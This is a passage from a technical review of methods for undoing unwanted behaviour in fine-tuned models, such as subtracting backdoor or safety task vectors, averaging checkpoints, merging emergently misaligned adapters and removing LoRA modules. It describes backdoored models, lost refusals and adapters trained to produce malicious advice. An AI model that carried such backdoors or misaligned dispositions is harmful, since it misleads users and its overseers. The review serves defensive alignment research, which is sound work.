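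A backdoor is unusually easy to subtract because, unlike flattery, it has a pattern that marks exactly the inputs on which the model's answer should change. The pattern separates these inputs from normal images, as weight disentanglement requires. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured a low disentanglement error between the vector they subtracted and the rest of the fine-tuning.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

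Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless material can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. As in the GPT-4o update, the same training brings both the useful learning and the unwanted change. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a remedy called RESTA. They model the fine-tuned weights as

θ_safe + τ_task − λδ

where θ_safe is the original chatbot, τ_task is the useful learning and δ is a safety vector, the difference between the original and a version without its safety behaviour. Adding γδ leaves an error of (λ − γ)δ, which disappears if γ equals λ. Adding the safety vector is therefore a way of subtracting the loss of safety.

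RESTA was tested on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. On average across these models and three sets of test questions, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The original model's rate on the same tests was about 1.5%. The LoRA result includes an extra step that sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning's weight changes to zero and enlarges the rest. Adding the safety vector without this step lowered scores on the new tasks by an average of 2.4% after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

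The restoration was less complete in Vietnamese, which was not used to derive the safety vector, and a test in English alone would not have shown this. On Vietnamese questions, restoration cut the rate of harmful answers after LoRA fine-tuning from 54% to 27%, still well above the original model's 10%.

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that RESTA did far more damage to newer models. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, its answers scored 0.44 for overlap with reference answers. RESTA reduced this to 0.18. When the task was sorting questions by topic, RESTA reduced accuracy from 63% to 25%. The losses were smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, whose overlap score fell from 0.44 to 0.34 and whose accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. The comparison with the 2024 results is not exact, because RESTA was a competitor to their own method and they had mixed harmful examples into the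 fine-tuning data. Even so, RESTA evidently does not preserve performance on every model as well as it did on Llama 2.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to parts of the safety vector that suppress general abilities. To filter these out, they run 128 harmful requests and the safe model's refusals through the network and record the output of each weight matrix. They then keep only the part of the safety vector that lies in the few directions in which these outputs vary most. With this low-rank version, Llama 3.1 refused at least 99% of harmful requests on every test. It scored 0.42 on the medical questions and 64% on sorting by topic.

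Another of their experiments shows how much unrelated change a safety vector can contain. Extra safety training lowered Llama 3.1's score on a set of difficult reasoning problems from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the low-rank part of this weight change to the original model made it refuse as often as the full change did, but it scored 68.5.

If τ_d is the saved record of the change to be undone, its side effects are part of that change, and a developer would want to subtract them too. But if the vector comes from a new fine-tuning run done to estimate the disposition, the model may never have had those side effects, in which case subtracting them does new damage.

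### Removing what a vector shares with others

Training on toxic comments also gives a model practice at writing ordinary sentences, so subtracting the whole weight change, or task vector, may remove some of its general ability. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues try to prevent this in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) by comparing the toxic task vector with those from unrelated fine-tunings.

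For each weight matrix, the researchers compute the set of output directions that each task vector can affect. Let P1 and P2 be the projections onto these sets for two vectors. The product P1P2 leaves a direction unchanged if it belongs to both sets (eigenvalue 1) and maps it to zero if it belongs to one set and is perpendicular to the other (eigenvalue 0). Real vectors never line up perfectly, so the researchers treat directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared. They remove the shared part from the toxic vector and subtract only the remainder from the weights.

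The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, using seven other fine-tuned models for comparison, including some trained on physics books and general instructions. The original model had a toxicity score of 79.1 on the ToxiGen test. Subtracting the ordinary toxic vector lowered it only to 73.1, and average performance on four control tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Subtracting the vector with its shared part removed lowered toxicity to 32.1 and kept the control average above 34. The control scores fell less when the researchers used more task vectors for comparison. But these results extrapolate from a model that had never had the toxic fine-tuning, using values of λ up to about 5, far beyond what undoing a change would require.

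Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, make a coarser separation, layer by layer. They compare each layer of a fine-tuned model's weight change with the change that originally taught the model to follow instructions, and give the layer more weight in the subtraction the more the two differ. In their forgetting experiment, they took a vector from an English model fine-tuned to refuse less and subtracted it from Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian and Thai versions of Llama 3. Those models had learned a language since the common starting point but had never had the training that produced the vector, so this too was extrapolation.

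Comparison with other task vectors is only a substitute for what a reversion needs, which is to know where the disposition's weight change overlaps with the later learning. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, come closer because they work with the inputs to each layer. Let Δ be the weight change in one layer, and let X be a matrix of that layer's inputs, recorded while the model reads a small sample of the material to be kept. They look for a new weight change T that stays near Δ but has little effect on those inputs, by minimising

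‖T − Δ‖² + μ‖XT‖²

The solution is

T = (I + μXᵀX)⁻¹Δ

which shrinks Δ most in the directions that the retained inputs use most, and leaves it alone in directions they do not use.

The factor in front of Δ has the same form as M = κ(H + κI)⁻¹, the matrix that describes how much of an old weight change survives later learning, with XᵀX in place of H and μ in place of 1/κ. Given the saved τ_d and a sample of the later training data, the same calculation would therefore estimate what is left to subtract. Zhang and colleagues used it to repair the output of existing unlearning methods, but their results suggest that the correction is worthwhile. In their tests on questions about invented authors, one unlearning method had reduced a small Llama model's score for reproducing the answers it was supposed to keep from 0.74 to 0.23. The correction raised the score to 0.66 with no loss of forgetting,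 using a sample of only about 3% of the material to be kept.

### Side effects in a robot controller

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested side effects more thoroughly than any of the experiments on images or text. Their model controlled a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions, and had learned ten skills together, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, they trained a separate expert from the same base model, computed its task vector, subtracted that vector from the ten-skill model, and tested the edited model on all ten skills.

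With λ = 1, subtracting any one of five skills largely removed it, while the others survived to some degree. Three more skills resisted the subtraction. Subtracting either of the remaining two destroyed all ten skills.

The researchers then chose a value of λ for each of the five successful cases and tested the edited models from new starting positions. The target skill failed in all 20 trials for each edit. But the other nine skills kept an average of only 52% of their original success rate, with averages for individual edits ranging from 4% to 78%. In four of the five cases, at least one skill that was supposed to survive failed completely.

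For the edit that did least harm, they also trained a model from scratch on the other nine skills, making this one of the few experiments with a reference model. The reference model succeeded at those skills in 95.6% of trials, compared with 73.9% for the edited model. The edited model also retained some of the removed skill. After 250 steps of retraining, it succeeded at that skill in 17 of 20 trials, while a model that had never learned it still failed every time.

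The task vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.01, but this did not predict the problem. The average was about the same in three other sets of tasks, where the researchers found no clean separation between the target and the other skills. This fits the linear theory, whose condition concerns the gradients on the other tasks' inputs, not the other task vectors.

Subtracting more than one skill did even more damage. Removing two skills with a reduced λ cut success at the control skills to 10%, and removing three or more left the model unable to do anything. A developer who wants to undo several dispositions therefore cannot assume that edits that work separately will work together.

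A robot's task may be especially sensitive to small errors because each movement changes the next camera image, whereas an image classifier's answers don't affect which pictures it gets next. A chatbot is in between. Its earlier words become part of its input, so errors can accumulate more over a long conversation than in a multiple-choice question.

### Choosing λ

Each method needs a value of λ, and the results can depend heavily on it. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this dependence in image models, using vectors from other models. With λ = 0.5, subtraction lowered accuracy on the target task by 23.0 percentage points and accuracy on two control tasks by 1.0 and 1.7. Increasing λ to 1 lowered target accuracy by another 12.2 points, but it also lowered control accuracy by another 3.5 and 5.0. Beyond 1, accuracy on all three tasks declined together, so the subtraction was no longer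 selective.

Researchers have used quite different rules to decide where to stop:

| Experiment | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues, images | Largest λ up to 1 that keeps 95% of control accuracy | A control task |
| Ilharco and colleagues, text | Largest λ up to 1 that keeps perplexity within 0.5 of the original | Ordinary text |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues, unknown pattern | Continue for about ten steps after the reconstructed pattern stops working, unless normal accuracy falls too far | Normal images and a reconstructed pattern |
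| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.5 for every model | No further data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Match the forgetting of the uncorrected update | A sample of the material to be forgotten |
| Wang and colleagues | Smallest λ at which the target skill always fails | Trials of the target and control skills |

These rules partly determine the published results. GPT-2's perplexity rose by exactly 0.5 because that was the limit Ilharco and colleagues had set. In the robot experiments, requiring the target skill to fail completely sometimes badly damaged the other skills. With λ = 1, one of the five skills was already down to 15% or less, and the other nine kept at least 44% of their success rate. The rule required λ = 1.25 to eliminate the remaining successes, and in the final test the other skills kept only 4% of their success rate.

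A developer who saved the difference θ1 − θ0 can start from λ = 1, though there may be no single λ that is exactly right once the model has learned more. The length of an estimated vector depends on how long the extra fine-tuning lasted, so a developer using one has to search for λ.

The search also has to aim to bring the disposition back to the reference model's level, which is a different goal from most of those in the table. θ0's score is usually the best available guide to that level. The developer has to test the disposition, the later knowledge and the control tasks at each λ, and keep some test questions out of the search for a final check.

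### Subtraction after later learning

Few experiments have subtracted an old disposition after substantial later learning. CLIP learned the implanted response together with the useful classes, the robot controller learned its skills together, and Llama lost some of its refusals during the same fine-tuning that taught it the new task. None of these models then trained for long on other material, so later learning had little chance to build on the behaviour before the researchers removed it.

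Two results partly cover this case. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed their safety vector from the original chatbot, and it still worked after the chatbot had learned from tens of thousands of new examples. Abdelraheem and colleagues removed a backdoor from models that had been merged with others after the attack, with almost no loss of normal accuracy. But the fine-tuning in the first study was short, and the merging in the second added weight changes that other models had learned separately, without the backdoor.

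A direct test would be to give a model a disposition, train it on new facts for different lengths of time, subtract the original τ_d at each point, and compare each edited model with a reference model for that point. This would show how quickly τ_d goes out of date, and whether the facts most at risk are those the model learned while expressing the disposition.

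## Experiments that blend checkpoints or move a weight change to a newer model

Interpolation averages the old checkpoint with the current one, so unlike subtraction it doesn't need a record of the change to be undone. Giving the old checkpoint a share α of the average multiplies both τ_d and τ_k by 1 − α. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, halving a model's flattery would therefore also remove half of what it had learned since the old checkpoint.

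In practice behaviour often depends on thresholds, so a habit and a fact can disappear at different points on the path back to θ0. Suppose a model gives an answer whenever its score for that answer is above zero. At θ0 the scores for a flattering reply and for a new fact were both −1, and training raised the first to 1 and the second to 9. If the scores change linearly, then a fraction α of the way back to θ0 the flattery score is 1 − 2α and the fact's score is 9 − 10α. The flattery stops at α = 0.5 and the fact survives until α = 0.9, so any value in between removes the flattery and keeps the fact. But averaging preserves longest whatever training established most firmly, so if the developer had trained the flattery hard and the model had seen the fact only once, averaging would erase the fact first.

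### Averaging the models from before and after fine-tuning

In an early image-classification experiment, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, which raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%. Its average accuracy on five related collections, which included sketches, sculptures and objects in odd places, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. They then averaged the original and fine-tuned weights equally, a method they called WiSE-FT. The averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other collections, both higher than the scores of the original and fine-tuned models.

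Part of the explanation may be that each model is most confident where it is most accurate. Wortsman and colleagues checked this on models in which they had fine-tuned only the last layer, because there averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The fine-tuned model's top answer led by a wider margin on ImageNet, and the original model's did on most of the other datasets, so the more accurate model usually determined the combined answer. When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the outputs, and it works only because the two checkpoints are linearly mode connected. Why accuracy along the path between them can exceed that of either checkpoint is an open question.

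This result is only partly encouraging for reversion. Averaging restored abilities that fine-tuning had weakened, which is what a developer wants when the unwanted change is a loss, such as a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests. But it also kept what fine-tuning had added, so a well-trained habit of flattery might survive averaging as easily as the ImageNet accuracy did.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried the method on lost refusals. They fine-tuned three small chatbots on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, programming and the use of software tools, then averaged each result with the original chatbot. They chose the share of each parent by performance on the new task alone, without looking at safety. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with harmful answers measured on 520 harmful requests:

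| Task | Task score: original, fine-tuned, averaged | Harmful answers: original, fine-tuned, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3%, 67.8%, 69.2% | 0%, 4.3%, 0.6% |
| Medical advice | 0.524, 0.571, 0.574 | 0%, 30.1%, 0.3% |
| Programming | 71.6%, 74.2%, 75.3% | 0%, 2.3%, 0.7% |
| Tool use | 0.898, 0.899, 0.927 | 0%, 0.8%, 0.8% |

On these measures, the averaged model kept all of its performance on the new task and regained nearly all of its refusals, except in tool use, where few had been lost. The recovery was less complete on a second set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the medical model's rate of harmful answers from 1.2% to 38.9%, and averaging lowered it to 4.1%. For Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on reasoning, the rate rose from 9.1% to 17.9%, and averaging lowered it only to 12.3%.

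This method is simpler than the safety vector of Bhardwaj and colleagues because it needs no extra fine-tuning run to estimate what to restore. But it was tested on an easy case, since nothing in the data trained the chatbots to comply with harmful requests. The loss of refusals was therefore probably shallow, like the flattery score of 1 in the example above. The fine-tuning also lasted at most 500 steps, and the medical score measures how closely an answer resembles a real doctor's, not whether the model has learned new facts.

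### Two behaviours in one weight change

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested whether two behaviours that a model acquired in the same fine-tuning fade together. They used models with emergent misalignment, which other researchers had made by training LoRA adapters on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter has a narrow behaviour that it was trained to produce, bad advice in its own field, and a broad one that nobody trained directly, malice on unrelated subjects.

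They diluted each adapter with a second one:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_adapter + λΔW_other

where ΔW is the weight change an adapter makes. The second adapter was usually a benign one for an unrelated task. They rescaled it in every layer to the size of the first, so that λ meant the same degree of dilution in each experiment.

To measure the broad behaviour, they asked eight general questions, such as what the model wishes for or how to make money quickly. To measure the narrow one, they asked the same kinds of question in a medical or financial setting. A language model judged about 1,400 coherent answers at each setting. Retention is the share of a behaviour that survives, after allowing for how often the base model already shows it:

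retention = (diluted rate − base rate) / (original rate − base rate)

The base models showed neither behaviour, so here retention is simply the diluted rate divided by the original one.

The broad misalignment faded before the narrow behaviour. For the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, the gap between them was 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the narrow behaviour. The experiment tested four adapters at seven mixing weights each. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 combinations, and the order never reversed. Two further benign adapters, one for mathematics and one for retrieval, gave the same pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. A control that shrank the adapter without mixing anything in, which amounts to averaging with the base model, also gave this pattern.

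The experiment compares a narrow disposition, giving bad medical advice, with broad misalignment. The bad advice outlasted the broad misalignment, but it isn't neutral knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that facts outlast dispositions. It does show that one scaling factor can shrink two behaviours by very different amounts. Anyone who blends checkpoints until the model passes a general test could therefore miss a narrower behaviour that remains. At λ = 0.4, most signs of broad misalignment had gone, but the model still gave harmful medical answers more than a third as often as before.

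Zhou and Rodolà trace the difference to redundancy. They kept random subsets of one adapter's weight changes, with no second adapter involved, and the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the entries left, the narrow behaviour in Qwen stood at roughly 30%, while the broad one never exceeded about 10%. By this account, a behaviour can survive the loss of some parts of the weight change if many parts support it independently. Whether newly learned facts are also redundant is a separate question, and may depend on how often they appeared in training.

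### When both parents have the disposition

The result of a merge depends greatly on the other parent. The medical and financial adapters had different narrow behaviours but shared the broad misalignment. When Zhou and Rodolà merged them with each other, 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment survived at every mixing weight, measured against the weighted average of the two parents. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B show the contrast:

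| Share of the second adapter (λ) | Broad misalignment left: benign partner | Broad misalignment left: misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 95% |

Averaging with an older checkpoint can therefore remove a disposition only if the older checkpoint lacks it. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was there before preference training. A developer who averaged one of those models with its checkpoint from just before that stage should expect most of the sycophancy to remain, because both are sycophantic.

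Another experiment in the same study tested whether merging can produce an ability that neither parent has. It used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. Zhou and Rodolà compared one oracle trained jointly on two tasks to two oracles trained on one task each. All three had to extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task that none of them had practised. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merging the single-task oracles gave success rates between 6.2% and 12.6% across all the merging rules and weights tested.

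The best possible combination of the two separate weight changes accounted for only 37% of the joint change's squared size. The missing part was useless on its own, but adding it back restored the ability almost in proportion to the amount added. The same could happen to a model that learns new material while it has a disposition. Some of what it can do at θ2 may come from the combination of the disposition and the new material, and no choice of strengths for separately trained weight changes would reproduce it.

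### TIES and DARE

Plain averaging treats every weight alike. TIES and DARE are popular merging rules designed to prevent task vectors from interfering with one another. TIES first discards the small entries of each task vector. For each weight, it then picks a positive or negative sign by vote and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE drops entries at random with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, for example, it drops about half the entries and doubles the others, so the expected change to each weight stays the same.

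Zhou and Rodolà compared these rules, in a run with fewer answers, by merging the misaligned adapters with benign ones. With a benign share of 0.2 on Qwen2.5-14B, plain averaging kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow behaviour. DARE kept about as much, at 56% and 76%, while TIES kept 26% and 50%. The order was similar for Llama and at other mixing weights. TIES reduced both behaviours more than the other rules did, and the broad one somewhat more than the narrow one. A developer trying to remove misalignment could get much the same effect by plain averaging with a larger benign share, which at 0.3 kept 34% and 50%.

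Farn and colleagues also tried DARE. On most tasks it restored about as many refusals as plain averaging, but for Llama 3 after medical fine-tuning, 5.6% of answers were still harmful with DARE, compared with 0.3% with averaging. They chose each method's mixing weight by task performance, so part of this difference may come from the weights.

### Keeping only the strongest parts of a weight change

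Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, also start from two checkpoints, but they keep some parts of the weight change in full and discard the rest. Their method, DG-Hard, uses a singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value. Random noise produces many small pieces of similar size, while consistent learning produces a few large ones. For a square matrix, the method keeps every piece larger than about 2.86 times the median size and adds only those pieces to the old checkpoint. This threshold comes from the statistics of noisy matrices. In one layer of a Llama model, 30 of 3,072 pieces were kept.

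Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks and tested the results on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 combinations of model, task and benchmark, scores fell by at least three percentage points in 30 and rose by at least three in 55. In the worst case, fine-tuning Qwen on medical exam questions cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%.

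| | DG-Hard | Equal average (WiSE-FT) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the losses recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Share of the incidental gains kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy kept on the fine-tuned task | 97.3% | 97.5% |

DG-Hard's main advantage over plain averaging was in keeping incidental gains. Averaging did slightly better on the most severe losses, recovering 92% of the lost mathematics score compared with DG-Hard's 88%. The advantage also depended on the model. DG-Hard had the better balance on six of Qwen's seven tasks, but averaging did better on four of Llama's.

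The last row of the table makes both methods look better than they are, because the models could already do part of each task before fine-tuning. On a test of logical reading, fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 48.6% to 68.0%. DG-Hard then lowered the score to 60.4%, and averaging lowered it to 61.8%, so each method removed about a third of that gain.

Abro and Tahir used no safety data, but their method also restored some refusals. Llama refused 88% of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, 75.5% afterwards and 84% after the repair. In Qwen, fine-tuning on question answering raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered them to 4.0%.

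This method cleans up side effects, but it would probably not undo a disposition that someone trained on purpose. Consistent training on flattering answers, for example, should produce large pieces, which the method keeps. It also removes nothing from a small LoRA adapter. An adapter of rank eight has at most eight pieces above zero in each matrix, so the median is zero and the method keeps them all. The method could still help a reversion if applied to τ_k, the later learning, which may contain diffuse changes in the model's manner along with the new knowledge.

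They also tested TIES and DARE as repairs for a single fine-tuned model. With only one task vector, there are no sign disagreements to resolve, and at their usual settings both methods leave the overall size of the change about the same or larger. Neither method helped much; after fine-tuning on the pronoun puzzle, Qwen's mathematics score was 57% with TIES and 56% with DARE, compared with 91% with plain averaging and 88% with DG-Hard.

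### Adding an old weight change to a newer model

A developer who has saved τ_d can subtract it from θ2 instead of averaging. But τ_d is the difference between two earlier checkpoints, and it may not have the same effect after more training.

The best evidence comes from developers with the opposite aim, who want to keep the effects of fine-tuning when they switch to a new base model. Several groups have tried adding the old weight change to the new model instead of repeating the fine-tuning. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the difference in weights between Meta's Llama 3.0 8B and its instruction-tuned chat version and added it to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the new base model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 36.4% to 83.3%. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 80.5%.

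In other subjects, the transferred change brought the model to roughly the level of the old chat version. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 29.9%, close to the old chat model's 28.8% and far below the new chat model's 50.3%. The weight change carried what the old fine-tuning had taught and none of the improvements from Meta's later fine-tuning, which is what a developer would want when removing an old disposition.

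Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, did the same with the 70B versions, and the resulting model reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. They also found that the weight changes that produced the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chat models pointed in similar directions, which they attribute to shared fine-tuning data, while changes from unrelated fine-tunings were almost perpendicular. Similar training therefore produced similar weight changes in both base models, which plain subtraction relies on.

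The two Llama versions are a mild test of ageing, however. The 8B base models scored within two percentage points of each other on all six of Lin and colleagues' tests, so whatever Meta changed between them had little effect on these abilities. Lin and colleagues set a harder test with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from the middle of pre-training. They used five. The first three come from a long first stage on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The last two come from a short second stage on higher-quality and more technical text, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data, computed the weight change, and added it to the other checkpoints. These are the GSM8K scores for the last two:

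| Weight change added | Fourth checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| From the first checkpoint | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| From the second | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| From the third | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| From the fourth | – | 77.1% |
| From the last | 72.9% | – |
| Direct fine-tuning instead | 75.7% | 75.5% |

A recent weight change worked slightly better than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. The change from the end of the first stage gave about half of the possible improvement. The oldest changes cut the score to less than a third of what it was with nothing added.

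The number of training steps is a poor guide to how outdated a weight change is. The first and third checkpoints are 629,000 steps apart, yet adding the change from the first still raised the third's score from 24.4% to 32.0%. The third and fourth are only 6,000 steps apart, but training on the new text in between raised the model's score from 24.4% to 64.5% without any transferred change. Lin and colleagues conclude that a transfer works best between checkpoints that are close together in a linearly connected region.

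### Why shared history matters

Moving a weight change between models can lower accuracy when they don't share a pre-training history. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) moved task vectors between two CLIP models that had been pre-trained separately. Adding a vector for recognising house numbers directly lowered accuracy on that task by 22 percentage points, and adding one for satellite pictures lowered accuracy on its task by almost 8. One cause is that separately trained networks can store the same feature in different neurons. When the researchers reordered one model's neurons to match the other's before the transfer, the same vectors raised accuracy by 3.6 and 5.0 points.

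Further training alone doesn't shuffle a model's neurons in this way, but it can still make stored weight changes out of date. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*. Each training step changes a layer's weights by a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, and a task vector is the sum of many such products. If later training alters the signals that reach the layer, or the way later layers use its output, the stored sum is based on signals the network no longer produces. Son and colleagues therefore adjust the vector on both the input and output sides, and report that earlier transfer methods fall well short of direct fine-tuning.

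*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) computes gradients on the newer model from a few examples and uses the gradients' signs to filter the old vector. This closes part of the gap to full fine-tuning. A developer who had kept some of the data behind a disposition could filter τ_d the same way before subtracting it.

### A disposition vector that has grown old

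The OLMo results suggest that an old disposition vector may lose its effect and that subtracting it could also damage what the model has learned since. The danger is probably smaller for a disposition such as flattery, because in the OLMo experiments the second stage of pre-training taught the same skill that the weight changes concerned. In the two-weight model, this corresponds to later inputs overlapping with the disposition's input. Later training on chemistry or current events may overlap less with flattery than mathematical text does with mathematics problems. Fine-tuning may also change a model's weights less than hundreds of thousands of pre-training steps do.

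The experiments also differ from a reversion in that they add a weight change to a model that never had it, whereas a reversion subtracts one from a model that has kept training with it in place. That training may already have removed some of the original change, which is why, under the theory of sequential learning, one should subtract Mτ_d instead of τ_d. A transfer experiment can show only whether the stored direction still produces the behaviour, so it can't reveal this loss.

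A developer can check this with little compute by adding a small extra amount of τ_d to a copy of θ2 and seeing whether the model flatters more. If it doesn't, or if it immediately loses some of its new knowledge, subtracting τ_d is unlikely to work either.

The choice of checkpoints used to compute the vectors also matters. *ACLArena* (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B model on four domains in sequence. Measured from the common base model, the weight changes after the e-commerce and instruction-following stages had a cosine of 0.98, because the later change included the earlier one. Measured from the start of each stage, all four changes were almost perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.004. Likewise, θ2 − θ0 includes the disposition, so it cannot be used to represent the later learning alone. However, the robot experiments of Wang and colleagues showed that low cosines do not guarantee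 a clean subtraction.

*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) is closer to the case of a model with new memories. It adds a weight change from reinforcement learning, which holds a skill, to a model that has since learned new material by fine-tuning. The model then answers questions about that material better, so a behavioural weight change can be combined with newly learned facts without destroying them. But the skill was meant to help the model use those facts, and the experiment again added a weight change rather than subtracting one.

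An outdated weight change can still be a useful starting point for more fine-tuning. The last OLMo checkpoint scored 19.6% with the oldest weight change added, but fine-tuning from there raised the score to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% from fine-tuning without the old change. Lin and colleagues also updated the weight change at every checkpoint by adding the latest version, fine-tuning briefly on the same data, and storing the new difference. This gave 67.0% on the third checkpoint, compared with 62.7% for a weight change that had not accumulated this way. On the last two checkpoints, the two methods scored almost the same.

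A developer who expects to revert a disposition could use a similar routine to keep the disposition vector current. After each round of learning, they would fine-tune a copy of the model on the data that produced the disposition, record the weight change, and discard the copy. The deployed model would never receive the extra training, and the vector would always come from a recent checkpoint.

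## Experiments with removable modules

Subtraction and averaging are attempts to remove a disposition from weights that also hold everything else the model has learned. A developer can instead keep the disposition out of those weights. If a program stores a LoRA adapter BA separately from the frozen weights W, deleting the adapter leaves exactly W, because training the adapter never changed W. The developer doesn't need to choose λ or estimate a vector.

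Many developers merge the adapter into W to save computation, which may make the recovery only approximate. Models often store their weights in 16-bit formats such as bf16, which keeps about three significant digits, so merging rounds the result. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged copies of 51 fine-tuned models on 3,406 test prompts. Only three of the merged copies met the criteria the researchers had set in advance, which required the same answer as the unmerged copy at least 99% of the time and a change of no more than 0.02 in the main scores.

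Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, builds a general proposal on exact removal, called reversible behavioural learning. It divides a model's weights into a frozen core θ and a behavioural part φ, and defines an unload operation that deletes φ. The Recoverability Factor measures how well a rollback worked:

RF = 1 − D(f0, f_rec) / D(f0, f_adapt)

Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ, and f0, f_adapt and f_rec are the original, adapted and rolled-back models. RF is 1 if the rollback restores the original outputs exactly.

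In Konduru's experiments, unloading the module restored the original outputs to within numerical precision, while models whose core weights had changed still differed after a reset. The exact rollback follows from freezing the core, since the same weights give the same outputs. A frozen core acts as a checkpoint that is always loaded, and ordinary fine-tuning can be reversed just as exactly if the developer saved a checkpoint beforehand. The Recoverability Factor also measures full restoration, so a model that kept its later knowledge would score below 1 because f0 never had that knowledge.

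### What removal leaves

The result of removing a disposition adapter depends on where the later knowledge is stored and whether the adapter was active while the model learned it. As before, τ_k is the change that later training makes with the disposition present, and τ_k* is the change it would make without the disposition.

| Where the later knowledge is | Disposition adapter during later training | Weights after removal |
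|---|---|---|
| In the same adapter | Trained further | θ0 |
| In a second adapter | Attached and frozen | θ0 + τ_k |
| In a second adapter | Absent | θ0 + τ_k* |
| In the base weights | Attached and frozen | θ0 + τ_k |
| In the base weights | Absent | θ0 + τ_k* |

The reference model is θ0 + τ_k*. Plain subtraction gives θ0 + τ_k, so removing an adapter that was active during later training has the same weakness as subtracting a saved task vector. The two-weight model would again output 2 instead of the 3 it learned for the input (1, 1).

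Removing the disposition adapter can also leave the model with the opposite disposition. Suppose the adapter holds (1, 0), so that the model outputs 1 on the input (1, 0), and later training teaches it to output 0 there. A second adapter learns (−1, 0) to cancel the disposition. Removing the disposition adapter leaves this correction in place, so the model outputs −1. Similarly, if a chatbot had learned to hold back its flattery, deleting the flattery adapter could make it hostile.

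### One adapter for both

In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately combined knowledge and disposition. They trained adapters on 638 essays by the Chinese writer Lu Xun so that a chatbot would reproduce his ideas as well as his style. The chatbot answered 88.0% of multiple-choice questions about the essays correctly, compared with 78.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.937 for matching his style, compared with 0.456 for the base model. Deleting the adapters would remove both gains.

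Deleting only some of the matrices would not separate the model's dispositions from what it has learned either. Each of the three tasks (multiple-choice questions, open questions and rewriting sentences in Lu Xun's style) has its own matrix B, but all three share one matrix A. Matrix A carries their common style and themes, and training on any of the tasks changes it.

An adapter meant to store only facts can also learn habits. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, study systems that store each document in its own adapter. Developers usually train each adapter on questions about its document, so it may learn both the document's contents and a way of answering questions.

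### Knowledge trained on top of the disposition

Su and colleagues' remedy is to train one adapter on the task first, freeze it, and train each document's adapter on top. They also discourage the document adapter from reading the same input directions as the task adapter. In one version, they add a penalty on the overlap

‖A_T A_Kᵀ‖²

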